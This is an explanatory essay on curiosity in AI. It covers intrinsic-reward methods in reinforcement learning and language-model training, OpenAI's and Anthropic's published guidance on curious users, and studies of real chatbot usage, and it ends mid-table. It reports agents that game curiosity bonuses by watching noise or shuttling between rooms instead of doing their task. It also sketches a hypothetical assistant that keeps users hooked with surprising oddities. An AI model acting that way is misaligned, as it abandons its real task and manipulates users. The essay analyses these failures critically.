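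Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that an ideal predictor's expected surprisal equals the information gain plus the randomness that would remain if the agent knew everything about how its environment worked. The information gain shrinks as the agent learns, but the remaining randomness does not.

Burda and colleagues used the game Montezuma's Revenge to compare random network distillation with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict which room it would be in next. The agent rewarded for prediction errors learned to go back and forth between the rooms and scored 400, far less than an agent with no curiosity bonus.

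The drop in error is hard to measure, so many researchers kept using the error itself. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure the drop. The error on real noise also varies around 1.0. If it happens to be 1.3 on one visit and 0.7 on the next, the agent records a drop of 0.6, which is a larger reward than the pattern ever gave. Only an average over many visits would show that the agent had learned nothing.

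Pathak's features handle leaves in a breeze, but not randomness that the agent itself triggers. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how an agent with a remote control for the television gets stuck again, because the picture now depends on the agent's action and so the features include it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tries to separate noise from novelty by adding to the agent's model a representation, formed after each event, of what was unpredictable about it. Random network distillation avoids the problem differently, because the numbers that the agent has to predict are completely determined by the screen it is looking at.

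### When a bonus pulls an agent from its task

Adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving. Suppose it can either finish a task in ten steps for an extrinsic reward of 1 or spend those steps watching noise, with a prediction error of 1.0 at each step. If the weight on curiosity is 0.2, watching the noise yields a total reward of 2, while finishing the task yields 1. More training will therefore reinforce watching the noise instead of doing the task. Caron and colleagues note more generally that a persistent bonus can bias an agent away from the best policy for its original task.

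Designers can reduce the weight over time, which is called decay. Once the weight in this example has fallen to 0.05, the agent gets 0.5 from the noise, which is less than it gets from the task. Designers can also clip the bonus, for instance at half the task reward, or choose an intrinsic reward that fades by itself. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain go to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works.

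Even a bonus that ignores noise can waste an agent's time. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a "curse of curiosity", in which the information needed to identify an environment completely is usually too much to gather, or even infinite. An agent that collects it indiscriminately may spend its lifetime on things that don't matter to its task. Rewarding the drop in error doesn't prevent this, because the world contains endless patterns that are learnable but irrelevant. They are irrelevant only relative to a task, though, and someone who thinks about prime numbers for pleasure may want to learn a fact even if it serves no further purpose.

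Curiosity can also affect behavior after a task is largely over. Once the agent with the random-network bonus had collected all the points it reliably could in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because dangerous situations are hard to get into and so remained rare in its experience.

The best intrinsic reward depends on the purpose of exploring. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in small worlds of corridors and rooms. Across 135 types of world, information gain was on average best for discovering every location and for building an accurate model, while novelty, which works like a visit count, was best for visiting all locations evenly. Agents that sought surprise tended to stay in rooms where their actions had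 random results, even after they had learned enough about the rest of the world. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures. However, unlike a language model, these agents started out knowing nothing about their worlds.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

When a language model practises mathematics problems with checkable answers, exploring means trying different ways to solve them. Models often settle too early on one way. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with a method they call Curiosity-Driven Exploration. Its first bonus depends on how improbable an answer is under the model that wrote it:

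bonus = −(1/*T*) × Σ log π(token | question and earlier tokens)

*T* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave to each. The bonus is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is. It would be about 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5.

Dai and colleagues limit the curiosity bonus to a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward. Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and the bonus can't exceed 0.5. If a familiar answer gets a bonus of 0.1 and an unusual one gets 0.5, the totals are 1.1 and 1.5 for right answers, and −0.9 and −0.5 for wrong ones. Training then favours unusual right answers the most and discourages familiar wrong ones the most, but no wrong answer can score higher than a right one.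 The cap works only if every answer earns a nonzero task reward, because a limit proportional to that reward would remove the bonus wherever the reward was zero.

The second bonus uses a critic, a network that estimates how much reward a partly written answer will eventually receive. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output layers, or heads, and trained each on a different random sample of the model's attempts. The heads' estimates should differ more for unfamiliar lines of reasoning than for familiar ones, so the bonus is the standard deviation of those estimates.

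The tests of both methods used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, and four sets of mathematics problems. The perplexity bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. With a different training algorithm, 16 critic heads raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two heads made almost no difference. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the perplexity bonus raised accuracy from 20.8% to 23.3%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

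The gain depended on reducing the weight of the curiosity bonus during training. When Dai and colleagues kept the weight constant, the average stayed at 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. A schedule that kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly gave the full gain.

The perplexity bonus also improved the model's calibration, and for questions that nobody can settle, this side effect may matter more than the scores. During ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it remained more confident when it was right. But Dai and colleagues could measure this improvement only because their problems had known answers.

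Perplexity is a doubtful measure of curiosity. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that perplexity bonuses reward unusual wording as if it were meaningful exploration, and that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. The cap and the marks for correctness limit this, but odd wording can still earn a bonus without expressing a new idea. Yang and colleagues also list a method called INTUITOR, which uses the model's certainty in its own answers as the only reward. The term "intrinsic motivation" therefore covers both a method that favours answers the model finds improbable and one that favours answers it is sure of. No study had yet compared these methods on a shared benchmark.

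*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the older idea of learning about an environment. A language model called the Statistician predicts what will happen after each action in a text game. A second language model, the Scientist, writes hypotheses in plain English about how the game works, and these are added to the Statistician's prompt. The Experimenter, a small reinforcement-learning agent, chooses actions in the game and earns reward for outcomes to which the Statistician gave a low probability. The Scientist then revises the hypotheses to fit the new evidence. A revision that makes the observed outcomes more probable always replaces the old version, and a worse one occasionally does.

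The game involves watering seeds to grow plants, and feeding plants to young animals. Without hypotheses, the correct result of watering a seed was never among the three outcomes the Statistician rated most probable. With hypotheses developed from the curious Experimenter's evidence, it was among them 74% of the time. The figures for feeding the animals were much lower, at 2% for small ones and 29% for large ones.

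Levy and colleagues also tried rewarding learning progress, which in theory should have worked better. With that reward, the figure for watering seeds was only 3%. Progress measured on single events was too erratic, and the Experimenter spent most of its time walking around. Prediction error did well partly because the game suited it. The game had no noise to get stuck on, and its descriptions of complicated events were harder for a language model to predict, so the reward led the Experimenter to the events most worth learning about. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to hold in more complex environments. When they changed the wording of the game's descriptions, the hypotheses no longer helped at all with growing plants or animals. Many of the hypotheses had included examples copied from the original game.

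Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a way to measure learning progress with less computation. They used in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as examples accumulate in its input while its weights stay the same. They first trained a model to predict observations in many randomly chosen environments, then froze it. A separate policy learned to choose observations, with a reward computed from the frozen model's predictions. Their new reward for an observation is how much better the model predicts everything that comes later when it has seen that observation than when the observation is hidden.

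One test was a version of Mastermind, the game of guessing a secret code of coloured pegs. In the ordinary game, a policy trained on surprisal did about as well as one trained directly on the task. In a noisy version, the game replaced any peg of one particular colour with a random one before giving feedback. The policy trained on surprisal now did worse than random guessing, while those trained on learning progress and the new reward still did well. The same thing happened when the policies had to measure an unknown curve in noisy and quiet places, and when they had to learn the rules of a game about potions and stones.

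In all these tests, one trial didn't affect the conditions of the next. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when actions do change the situation, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions can match information gain in every environment. For example, knowing which room of a building you are in helps you predict which room you will enter next, even if you have learned nothing new about the building. A reward based on predictions can't always separate that kind of improvement from learning. A conversation is more like the building than the tests, since each message changes what the other person will say next. Elmoznino and colleagues add that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated compared with the ideal predictor in their proofs.

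### Sampling and investigating

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that current language-model agents do not explore curiously. An agent can generate many ideas, search through them and look things up, but its weights stay fixed while it works, so in their view it only samples in different ways from the same model. They give the example of an agent studying a new material. An agent that merely samples proposes varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent predicts how each possible experiment would turn out under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to choose the next.

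Under one proposal, the word "curiosity" would apply only to systems that meet four commitments, with a fifth for open-ended inquiry. The proposal includes behavioural tests for the first four.

| Commitment | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions | The agent predicts an outcome before acting, and researchers compare it with what happens |
| Update those predictions from the current interaction | Errors on new cases fall by more than they do for a control agent that did not see the observations |
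| Act in order to learn | Between actions of similar value to the task, the agent picks the more informative one, and stops doing so when researchers remove the intrinsic signal |
| Retain the improvement | Accuracy survives when researchers clear the context but keep the agent's stored state, and is lost when they erase both |
| Choose what to investigate | None |

By this standard, Curiosity-Driven Exploration doesn't meet the first commitment, because perplexity concerns the model's own text and doesn't measure how the world will respond. WorldLLM meets the first four commitments but not the fifth, because people specified the environment that its hypotheses are about. Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that meets all five.

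In-context learning is a natural reply, since an agent can improve its predictions by interacting with its environment and gathering observations in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two commitments. They argue that it fails the third because the task still determines what the agent does, and that it fails the fourth because the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context. They say prompting can't fix either failure. They also cite Engländer and colleagues, who found that agents discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it.

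This reply is stronger than Amayuelas and colleagues allow. Their own third test could settle whether an agent picks the more informative of two experiments when a user asks it to. An agent can also write its conclusions in a file and read them the next day. The researchers grant that a system with memory could meet the commitments, though they expect that lasting learning at scale may require changing the weights. But WorldLLM, one of their model cases, never changes its language models' weights, so fixed weights can't be what separates sampling from investigating. The difference is whether the system uses its predictions to decide what to find out next. The paper's claim about current agents is most convincing where designers left that step out.

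For models whose relevant workings are hidden, the paper concludes only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. The evidence supports this claim but not the stronger one that the title suggests.

### What carries over to conversation

These methods make an agent explore in order to learn about its environment or to score better on a task. None of them rewards serving another person's curiosity, because the rewards are calculated from the agent's own visits, errors and beliefs, not from what a user understands or enjoys. When a user wonders how the planets keep their orbits, the assistant already predicts the standard explanation well, so a reward for its own learning would give it almost no reason to explain. A curiosity reward for learning about the user comes closer, but it still depends on what the assistant finds out.

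An assistant trained with Curiosity-Driven Exploration receives a bonus for novelty during training, not while it talks to someone, and the most successful schedule removed the bonus before training ended. The trained model solves slightly more mathematics problems, but this isn't evidence that it will pursue an idle question with more interest.

Speculative questions are also difficult to reward through prediction error or learning progress, because both need an outcome to compare with the agent's prediction. An experiment on a new material provides one, but no outcome will show whether numbers exist. A reward for compression might still apply, since a philosophical theory can account for many separate observations about numbers with a few principles. But such a theory can be false, and rewarding compression alone could favour the sort of grand unifying idea that a user feels flattered to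 have just thought of.

Designers of AI assistants also have to decide how much weight to give curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent should balance its curiosity against a user's request when its possible actions include anything it could write. Decay and clipping offer a starting point. For example, an assistant could keep digressions to a small fraction of its reply when the user has a deadline. But the designer of a game agent can tell from the score when exploration has stopped helping, and there is no such score when a user is thinking for pleasure.

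An assistant rewarded for surprising its user also resembles the noisy television, though this is an analogy that none of these experiments tested. Suppose a company trained an assistant to produce replies that users rated as surprising. A clear account of gravity and sideways motion would surprise a user once. A stream of unrelated oddities about space could keep surprising them for an hour, as noise keeps producing prediction errors, and leave them no better able to say why the Earth doesn't fall into the sun. The assistant would be more like the agent with the remote control than the one that only watches, because it would be producing the surprises it was rewarded for.

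The analogy is imperfect because a bored user can close the window, while an agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to leave. In a parallel to the remedy, a company could reward an assistant for improving what users can work out for themselves, for example by asking users before and after the conversation what the planets would do if the sun lost half its mass. That test would suit only users who want to understand orbits.

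## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules ask of their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its assistant to treat a curious user in its *Model Spec*, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does the same in a document it calls a constitution. Both are evidence of what the companies intend, but only measurement can show whether the models behave as intended. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave. It admits that training can lag behind the text or teach models something inconsistent with it.

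OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since the October 2025 edition, which contains the example about planetary orbits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update in December 2025 that added principles for teenage users, and one in August 2026 that clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had removed the "Be curious" section. That section is still useful because its graded examples show what OpenAI meant by serving a user's curiosity.

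### How OpenAI graded replies to curious users

Most of "Be curious" (OpenAI, 2025) describes the assistant's own attitude. The assistant appreciates knowledge and beauty, likes untangling difficult problems, and hopes to find "unexpected insights with users". But the two examples are about how it treats the user's curiosity.

In one of them, a user has heard a friend mention end-to-end encryption and wants the gist of how it works without "hardcore math". The assistant explains that apps scramble messages with keys, then asks whether the user would rather hear how apps agree on those keys or why the math is hard to reverse. The user chooses the keys and asks how two apps can agree on one if it is supposed to be private. OpenAI grades three possible replies.

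The approved reply begins "That's the clever part!" and describes a method called Diffie–Hellman. Each app combines a private random number with public values, using a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and both arrive at the same secret number without ever sending it. The reply describes this as elegant and includes a question about whether the user has ever looked at network traffic with a tool like Wireshark. OpenAI praises it for respecting the user's wonder "without romanticizing". The second reply, which OpenAI marks down as dry, gives much the same information in textbook style and offers to outline the steps. The third, which OpenAI calls performative, describes an "intricate mathematical dance" in which numbers whirl around until a secret pops out.

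Since the approved and dry replies explain almost the same things, OpenAI is mainly grading tone. Neither reply shows the user why the method works, though a small example could do so without hard mathematics. Suppose the public numbers are 2 and 11. One app secretly picks 3, calculates 2³ = 8, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 8. The other picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16 and sends the remainder, 5. The first app then raises 5 to its secret power of 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. The second raises 8 to the power of 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 8 and 5, but neither secret power. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could find the powers by trying them all, so real apps use enormous ones. This example might help a user who wanted to understand the method more than being told that it is elegant.

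All three replies end with a question or an offer, as do all three graded replies about orbits, so ending with one doesn't earn OpenAI's approval. "Would you like me to outline the steps?" fits Borah and colleagues' category of engagement maintenance. The approved question about Wireshark is friendlier, but it shifts from understanding to a specialist's tool, and this user had asked to skip the technicalities. The most useful question comes earlier, in a message that OpenAI doesn't grade, where the assistant gives a short explanation and then names two directions, so the user can say where to go next in a few words.

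### Questions, length and directness

OpenAI had two neighbouring sections on how much an assistant should say and ask. In "Be interesting and interested", it wanted facts and anecdotes that make an answer enjoyable without turning the assistant into a know-it-all. The example was a new birdwatcher who kept seeing small, quick birds, some with yellow on them. In the approved reply, the assistant suggested warblers or goldfinches, mentioned the goldfinch's bouncing flight, and asked whether the birds were near trees, bushes or feeders. OpenAI rejected one reply as "transactional", although it contained similar facts, and another as overeager. The overeager reply contained three questions, about height, sounds and a bird-identification app, while the approved one contained only the question about location, whose answer would help identify the bird.

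"Have conversational sense" called for longer answers when a user explores a complicated topic, such as quantum mechanics, and shorter ones when the user wants to chat, asks a simple factual question or is "trying to bounce ideas off" the assistant. Someone who wonders aloud whether numbers exist could be exploring a complicated topic or bouncing ideas off the assistant, so the section supported either length. Any questions the assistant asked were to be relevant, specific and meant to serve the user's interests and goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going".

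OpenAI's examples don't fit that rule well. When a user writes "That makes a lot of sense, thank you", the approved reply is "No problem. Anything else I can help you with?", which OpenAI explains keeps the conversation open. Nothing in the question is specific to the user. When the user adds that they will talk to the assistant later, OpenAI marks almost the same question as oblivious to what the user wants. The distinction is reasonable for people who sign off clearly, but many people stop typing without saying they are done.

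Other parts of the document favored brevity. Under "Be clear and direct," the assistant was supposed to answer a question directly, without a list of facts, and to avoid purple prose. If a user asks for the capital of France, for example, it should name Paris and leave out the country's cuisine. In its guidance on length, OpenAI discouraged uninformative text because it wastes users' time and the money of developers, who generally pay by the token. OpenAI wrote little about speculative questions, but it discouraged excessive hedging and wanted the assistant to say when it was speculating. A good answer about whether numbers exist would therefore mark which claims are uncertain without adding a disclaimer to every sentence.

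The edition also had the assistant assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning and truth-seeking. This gives the assistant a reason to mention that the orbits are ellipses when a user has called them perfect. But the assumption is about users in general, and a parent who needs one sentence for a child at dinner may not want to learn more that evening.

OpenAI gives each section of its rules a level of authority, and "Be curious" formally ranked above "Be clear and direct". The first was a user-level default, which only an explicit instruction could override, and the second was a guideline, which context alone could override. OpenAI later explained that it makes tone and style guidelines, and keeps user-level defaults for things like truthfulness and objectivity, which shouldn't change with the mood of a conversation. By that reasoning, "Be curious" should have been a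 guideline. On a strict reading, clipped messages showing that a user was in a hurry did not override it, although "Have conversational sense" had the same authority and would have justified a short reply.

OpenAI wrote that the assistant "genuinely enjoys" getting closer to the truth, but in another section told it not to pretend to have feelings. The assistant would break the second rule by saying it was sad because cosmic rays had flipped its bits. The two instructions are in some tension, but they are compatible if the enjoyment is meant to show in how the assistant explains things. The approved reply about encryption fits this reading, since it calls the mathematics elegant but doesn't claim to have enjoyed it.

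### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI built the current edition of its Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The value closest to curiosity is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports two entries from OpenAI's list of changes: style should now depend more on what users prefer, and a new principle covers supporting users'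 own understanding and decisions.

OpenAI thus shifted its focus from the assistant's curiosity to the user's understanding. This helps because the people who might remark on the planets want different things, and an assistant with a fixed enthusiasm for discovery will suit only some of them. But a new user has shown no preferences, so the assistant still needs a default for its first reply. Mowshowitz has a different objection. OpenAI said it was retiring style guidance when it removed the sections on curiosity and love of humanity, but Mowshowitz thinks these were never merely matters of style. The objection has some force, because an assistant can adopt a user's preferred tone and still fail to notice what is interesting in the question.

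In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to "an opportunity to think more deliberately", as well as what they seem to want immediately. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. If an assistant expects the amateur who is stuck on a proof to regret reading the solution, it could therefore offer a hint first. It should provide the proof if the amateur still asks for it.

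Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases, because several considerations already settle their answers. The choice of examples matters because OpenAI uses them both to mark a distinction and to demonstrate the style it wants. The orbit and encryption examples were flawed, but they showed a model the difference between sharing someone's interest and pretending to share it.

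OpenAI's product updates also reflect its priorities. In January 2026, it changed the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. In March it reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing is a crude way to keep users engaged, and cutting it fits the old rule about questions. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering in ChatGPT for people on the free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. Shorter replies are better for users who want a fact, but users who want to explore have to do more of the asking themselves.

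### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) covers the company's general-access models, but not all of its specialised models. Anthropic relies more on describing the character it hopes Claude will have than on setting rules for particular replies.

Anthropic's account of helpfulness starts with what a person immediately wants, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. Claude should also consider the person's final goals, the deeper aims behind the request. A programmer who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the person's unstated standards, their right to make their own decisions, and their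 long-term wellbeing.

This scheme fits tasks more easily than inquiry for its own sake. A user wants the bug fixed so that the program works, but may ask whether numbers exist only out of interest in numbers. Claude could wrongly assume a further purpose, such as an essay the user has to write. The scheme still works if a final goal can be an activity, as it is for Nguyen's striving player, but none of Anthropic's examples of final goals is an activity.

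Anthropic's guidance on reliance is more directly useful. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection, and notes that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. By this standard, an amateur who asks for a proof should get it, and one who has mentioned wanting to get better at proofs should probably get a hint. OpenAI's 2025 default is instead to assume that users want to learn unless there is reason to think otherwise. Anthropic's approach is less likely to impose a lesson on someone, but it will miss people who would have liked to work something out themselves and didn't think to mention it.

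Anthropic wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. People go back to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. The comparison rules out ending every answer with a question designed to bring the user back, but it allows long conversations, since good friends sometimes talk about philosophy late into the night. A friend usually knows whether the other person has to get up early, though, and an assistant may not. OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site" also requires judgment, since an hour spent wondering about numbers may or may not be beneficial.

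The constitution lists curiosity among the traits Anthropic hopes Claude has, along with calm, warmth, directness, openness and courage. Anthropic also hopes Claude can play and appreciate the beauty and wonder of the world, and thinks encouraging some human-like qualities in Claude "may be actively desirable". These passages concern Claude's own psychology, and they don't establish that Claude should share its interests with a user who hasn't asked about them. Directness, which is on the same list, would often favour a shorter reply.

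The idea is older than the constitution. In *Claude's Character*, a 2024 post, Anthropic explained that it had begun training for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness with its Claude 3 models. But it warned in the same post that an excessive desire to be engaging would be undesirable.

The part of Anthropic's constitution most relevant to speculative questions is about truth-seeking. Anthropic wants Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas and not to offer empty validation. If a user proposes that time is an illusion produced by memory, Claude shouldn't just call the idea profound. It could ask how the theory explains two strangers' clocks agreeing, which takes the idea more seriously than praise would. In its October 2025 revision, OpenAI addressed a more worrying version of the same problem by adding example replies to people with ungrounded beliefs, in which the model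 acknowledges their feelings without reinforcing the ideas.

### A philosophical aside put to an assistant at work

A programmer using a coding assistant might ask, while some tests run, "Do numbers actually exist, or did we make them up?" How the assistant should respond depends largely on what the operator has written. One sample prompt in the 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules begins by describing the model as "part of a coding help application, assisting users with their coding problems". This sentence could limit what the assistant may discuss or simply describe what the product is for.

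Under OpenAI's chain of command, a developer's instructions override a user's request that conflicts with their wording or implied intent. The wording of that prompt doesn't forbid philosophy, but the model has to guess whether its intent does, because the company probably never considered the matter. Anthropic asks Claude to make a similar guess. When the operator's prompt doesn't cover a topic, Claude should lean toward helping within the spirit of the prompt. In Anthropic's example, Claude is deployed to support customers of one software product, and a user asks a general coding question. Claude can usually answer, because the operator would probably want it to. A question about whether numbers exist is less related to the product than a coding question is, though a short answer costs the operator very little.

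If a programmer waiting for tests to finish asks whether numbers exist, both texts seem to allow a short reply. The assistant could say that philosophers disagree, and that some think numbers exist independently of us, partly because physics seems unable to do without them, while others think they are useful fictions. It could add that the code will run either way. The programmer can read this in a few seconds and think about it until the tests finish.

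If a bank tells its customer-service assistant to discuss only customers' accounts, the assistant should decline other questions under either company's rules. Anthropic has Claude follow restrictive instructions when there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. Its example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, perhaps to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should still be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, and trusts that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Competition gives users little protection here, since hardly anyone will change banks because a chatbot wouldn't answer a question asked out of curiosity. But users also lose little, because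 they can ask a general assistant instead.

The two companies differ more in what they expect the assistant to bring to the conversation. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. A model whose character includes curiosity might readily take up the programmer's question even though no rule mentions it. OpenAI's current model should take more of its cues from the user, including from earlier conversations. If the programmer often turns to philosophy, a longer reply may be welcome, although Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also warns against overgeneralising from such history.

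Neither company's text settles what the assistant should do if the programmer keeps asking questions. The programmer might reply, "But then what about imaginary numbers?", and three messages later still be enjoying a philosophical discussion that the operator is paying for, though the tests have finished. Nobody has broken a rule. The assistant could mention once that the results are in and let the programmer decide whether to continue, but it would have to guess what the operator would tolerate. An operator that cares can address this with one line in the system prompt, such as permission for brief digressions when the user starts them.

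## What records of real conversations show

Records of conversations can show how common curious users are and how assistants have treated them in practice.

The best-known study of these records is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by a team from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke. The team studied consumer accounts, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. A language model labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the messages. The team checked the labels against people's judgments of messages from a public dataset. The model classified 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing, based on the user's intent.

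### Curiosity in the usage figures

None of these three categories is for curiosity. Chatterji and colleagues define asking as seeking "information or clarification to inform a decision", in the passage that National Review quotes. Someone who wonders how the planets keep their orbits has no decision to make, but a classifier with three choices would almost certainly label the question as asking. A remark that the orbits are incredible would probably count as expressing, a leftover category that OpenAI says usually involves "personal reflection, exploration, and play". A request for a poem about the planets would count as doing. One person's interest in the planets could therefore produce messages in all three categories within a few minutes.

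The study's topic labels don't isolate curiosity either. According to United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, seeking information had grown to 24% of messages, and tutoring made up about 10%. A question about orbits could fall into either category, alongside requests for recipes or help with homework. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, but that group includes requests for meal plans as well as questions about whether numbers exist. The study also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in and people under 18, who probably ask more than their share of questions about planets.

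The study doesn't estimate how many messages come from curiosity alone, but it does show that even a tiny share would be a large number. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and one percent of that would be more than 25 million.

Other researchers have studied only curious questions instead of all messages. In *Quriosity* (2025), Ceraolo and colleagues collected naturally occurring, curiosity-driven questions and used them to study how people ask about causes. A collection like this can show what curious questions look like, but not what share of an assistant's conversations they make up, because the researchers chose the questions for being curious.

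In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, using automatic summaries of each conversation's topic and intent. "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the topic rankings during the early hours of the morning, while travel reached its highest rank during commuting hours.

Ranks are easy to misread, though. Suppose that at noon, 500 of 10,000 conversations are about travel and 300 are about philosophy, and that at 3 a.m., 20 of 1,000 are about travel and 30 are about philosophy. Philosophy has overtaken travel, but its share is still 3% and the number of conversations about it has fallen by 90%. The category also includes practical questions, such as when a fast ends, and requests from students finishing philosophy essays. The time of day is at best weak evidence that a user wants to think something through.

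Usage studies from 2026 suggest that fixed categories hide much of this activity. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's categories, then had a program group them by similarity without preset categories. The second method found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil, which OpenAI's scheme had included under general headings such as practical guidance. The share of conversations classed as Expressing also grew in every country over about three years, from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more.

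These people did paid online micro-work and two-thirds of them were men, so they don't represent their countries. The method would also miss some digressions because, to save money, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned OpenAI's topics from only the first five exchanges of each conversation. If a student began with algebra homework and was asking whether numbers exist by the tenth exchange, the conversation would still count as homework.

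The measured share of exploratory use also depends on whether a study counts messages or conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that conversations involving learning, advice or reflection ran longer than requests for a single product. Translation averaged 1.35 turns and image requests 1.08. Suppose one conversation in 20 is exploratory and contains eight messages, while the other 19 contain two each. Exploration then makes up 5% of conversations but about 17% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted conversations, so their percentages could differ even if their users behaved the same way.

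Even a category that seems to cover questions pursued for their own sake may include other requests. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) sorts messages into task execution, socialisation and "Knowledge Exploration". The last of these includes a request for a detailed prompt for generating "cinematic portraits of a young man". The user wanted this information in order to make a picture.

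### What users don't say

A message is often poor evidence of why someone sent it. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models and to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. Three leading models then tried to infer the resulting 10,174 notes from the conversations, and another model scored their guesses from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning. The guesses averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, where 3 meant partial overlap.

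Remarks like "it's kind of incredible" are therefore ambiguous on subjects other than planets too. The assistant also can't rely on the user's next message to clear up the ambiguity. Jin and colleagues scored how well people's next messages conveyed their reactions to the previous reply, and the average was 2.00, which meant minimal overlap. They found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes but 450 in the messages. A user who wanted to explore and got one sentence may say thanks and leave, and a company that learns only from messages would count the exchange as a success.

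*ThoughtTrace* doesn't measure how often users were motivated by curiosity. Jin and colleagues sorted users' reasons into seven types, none of which is curiosity. The most common were "Task Motivation & Goal", at 36.9%, and "Task Continuation", at 21.4%. The study's instructions may also have discouraged curiosity, since they told each participant to complete two tasks of their own choosing in ten minutes each. Someone who might wonder about numbers in their spare time would probably choose a task like planning a holiday instead. Even so, 57% of users' messages extended or deepened an earlier request, so people readily take a conversation further when they have a reason to.

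### What assistants ask

An assistant can also take a conversation further by asking questions. Borah and colleagues sorted the questions that assistants asked in four public sets of conversations into twelve types, including curiosity-oriented questions and engagement maintenance. The examples below are invented to fit a conversation about orbits.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-oriented | Information gap | What would we need to know to predict an orbit? |
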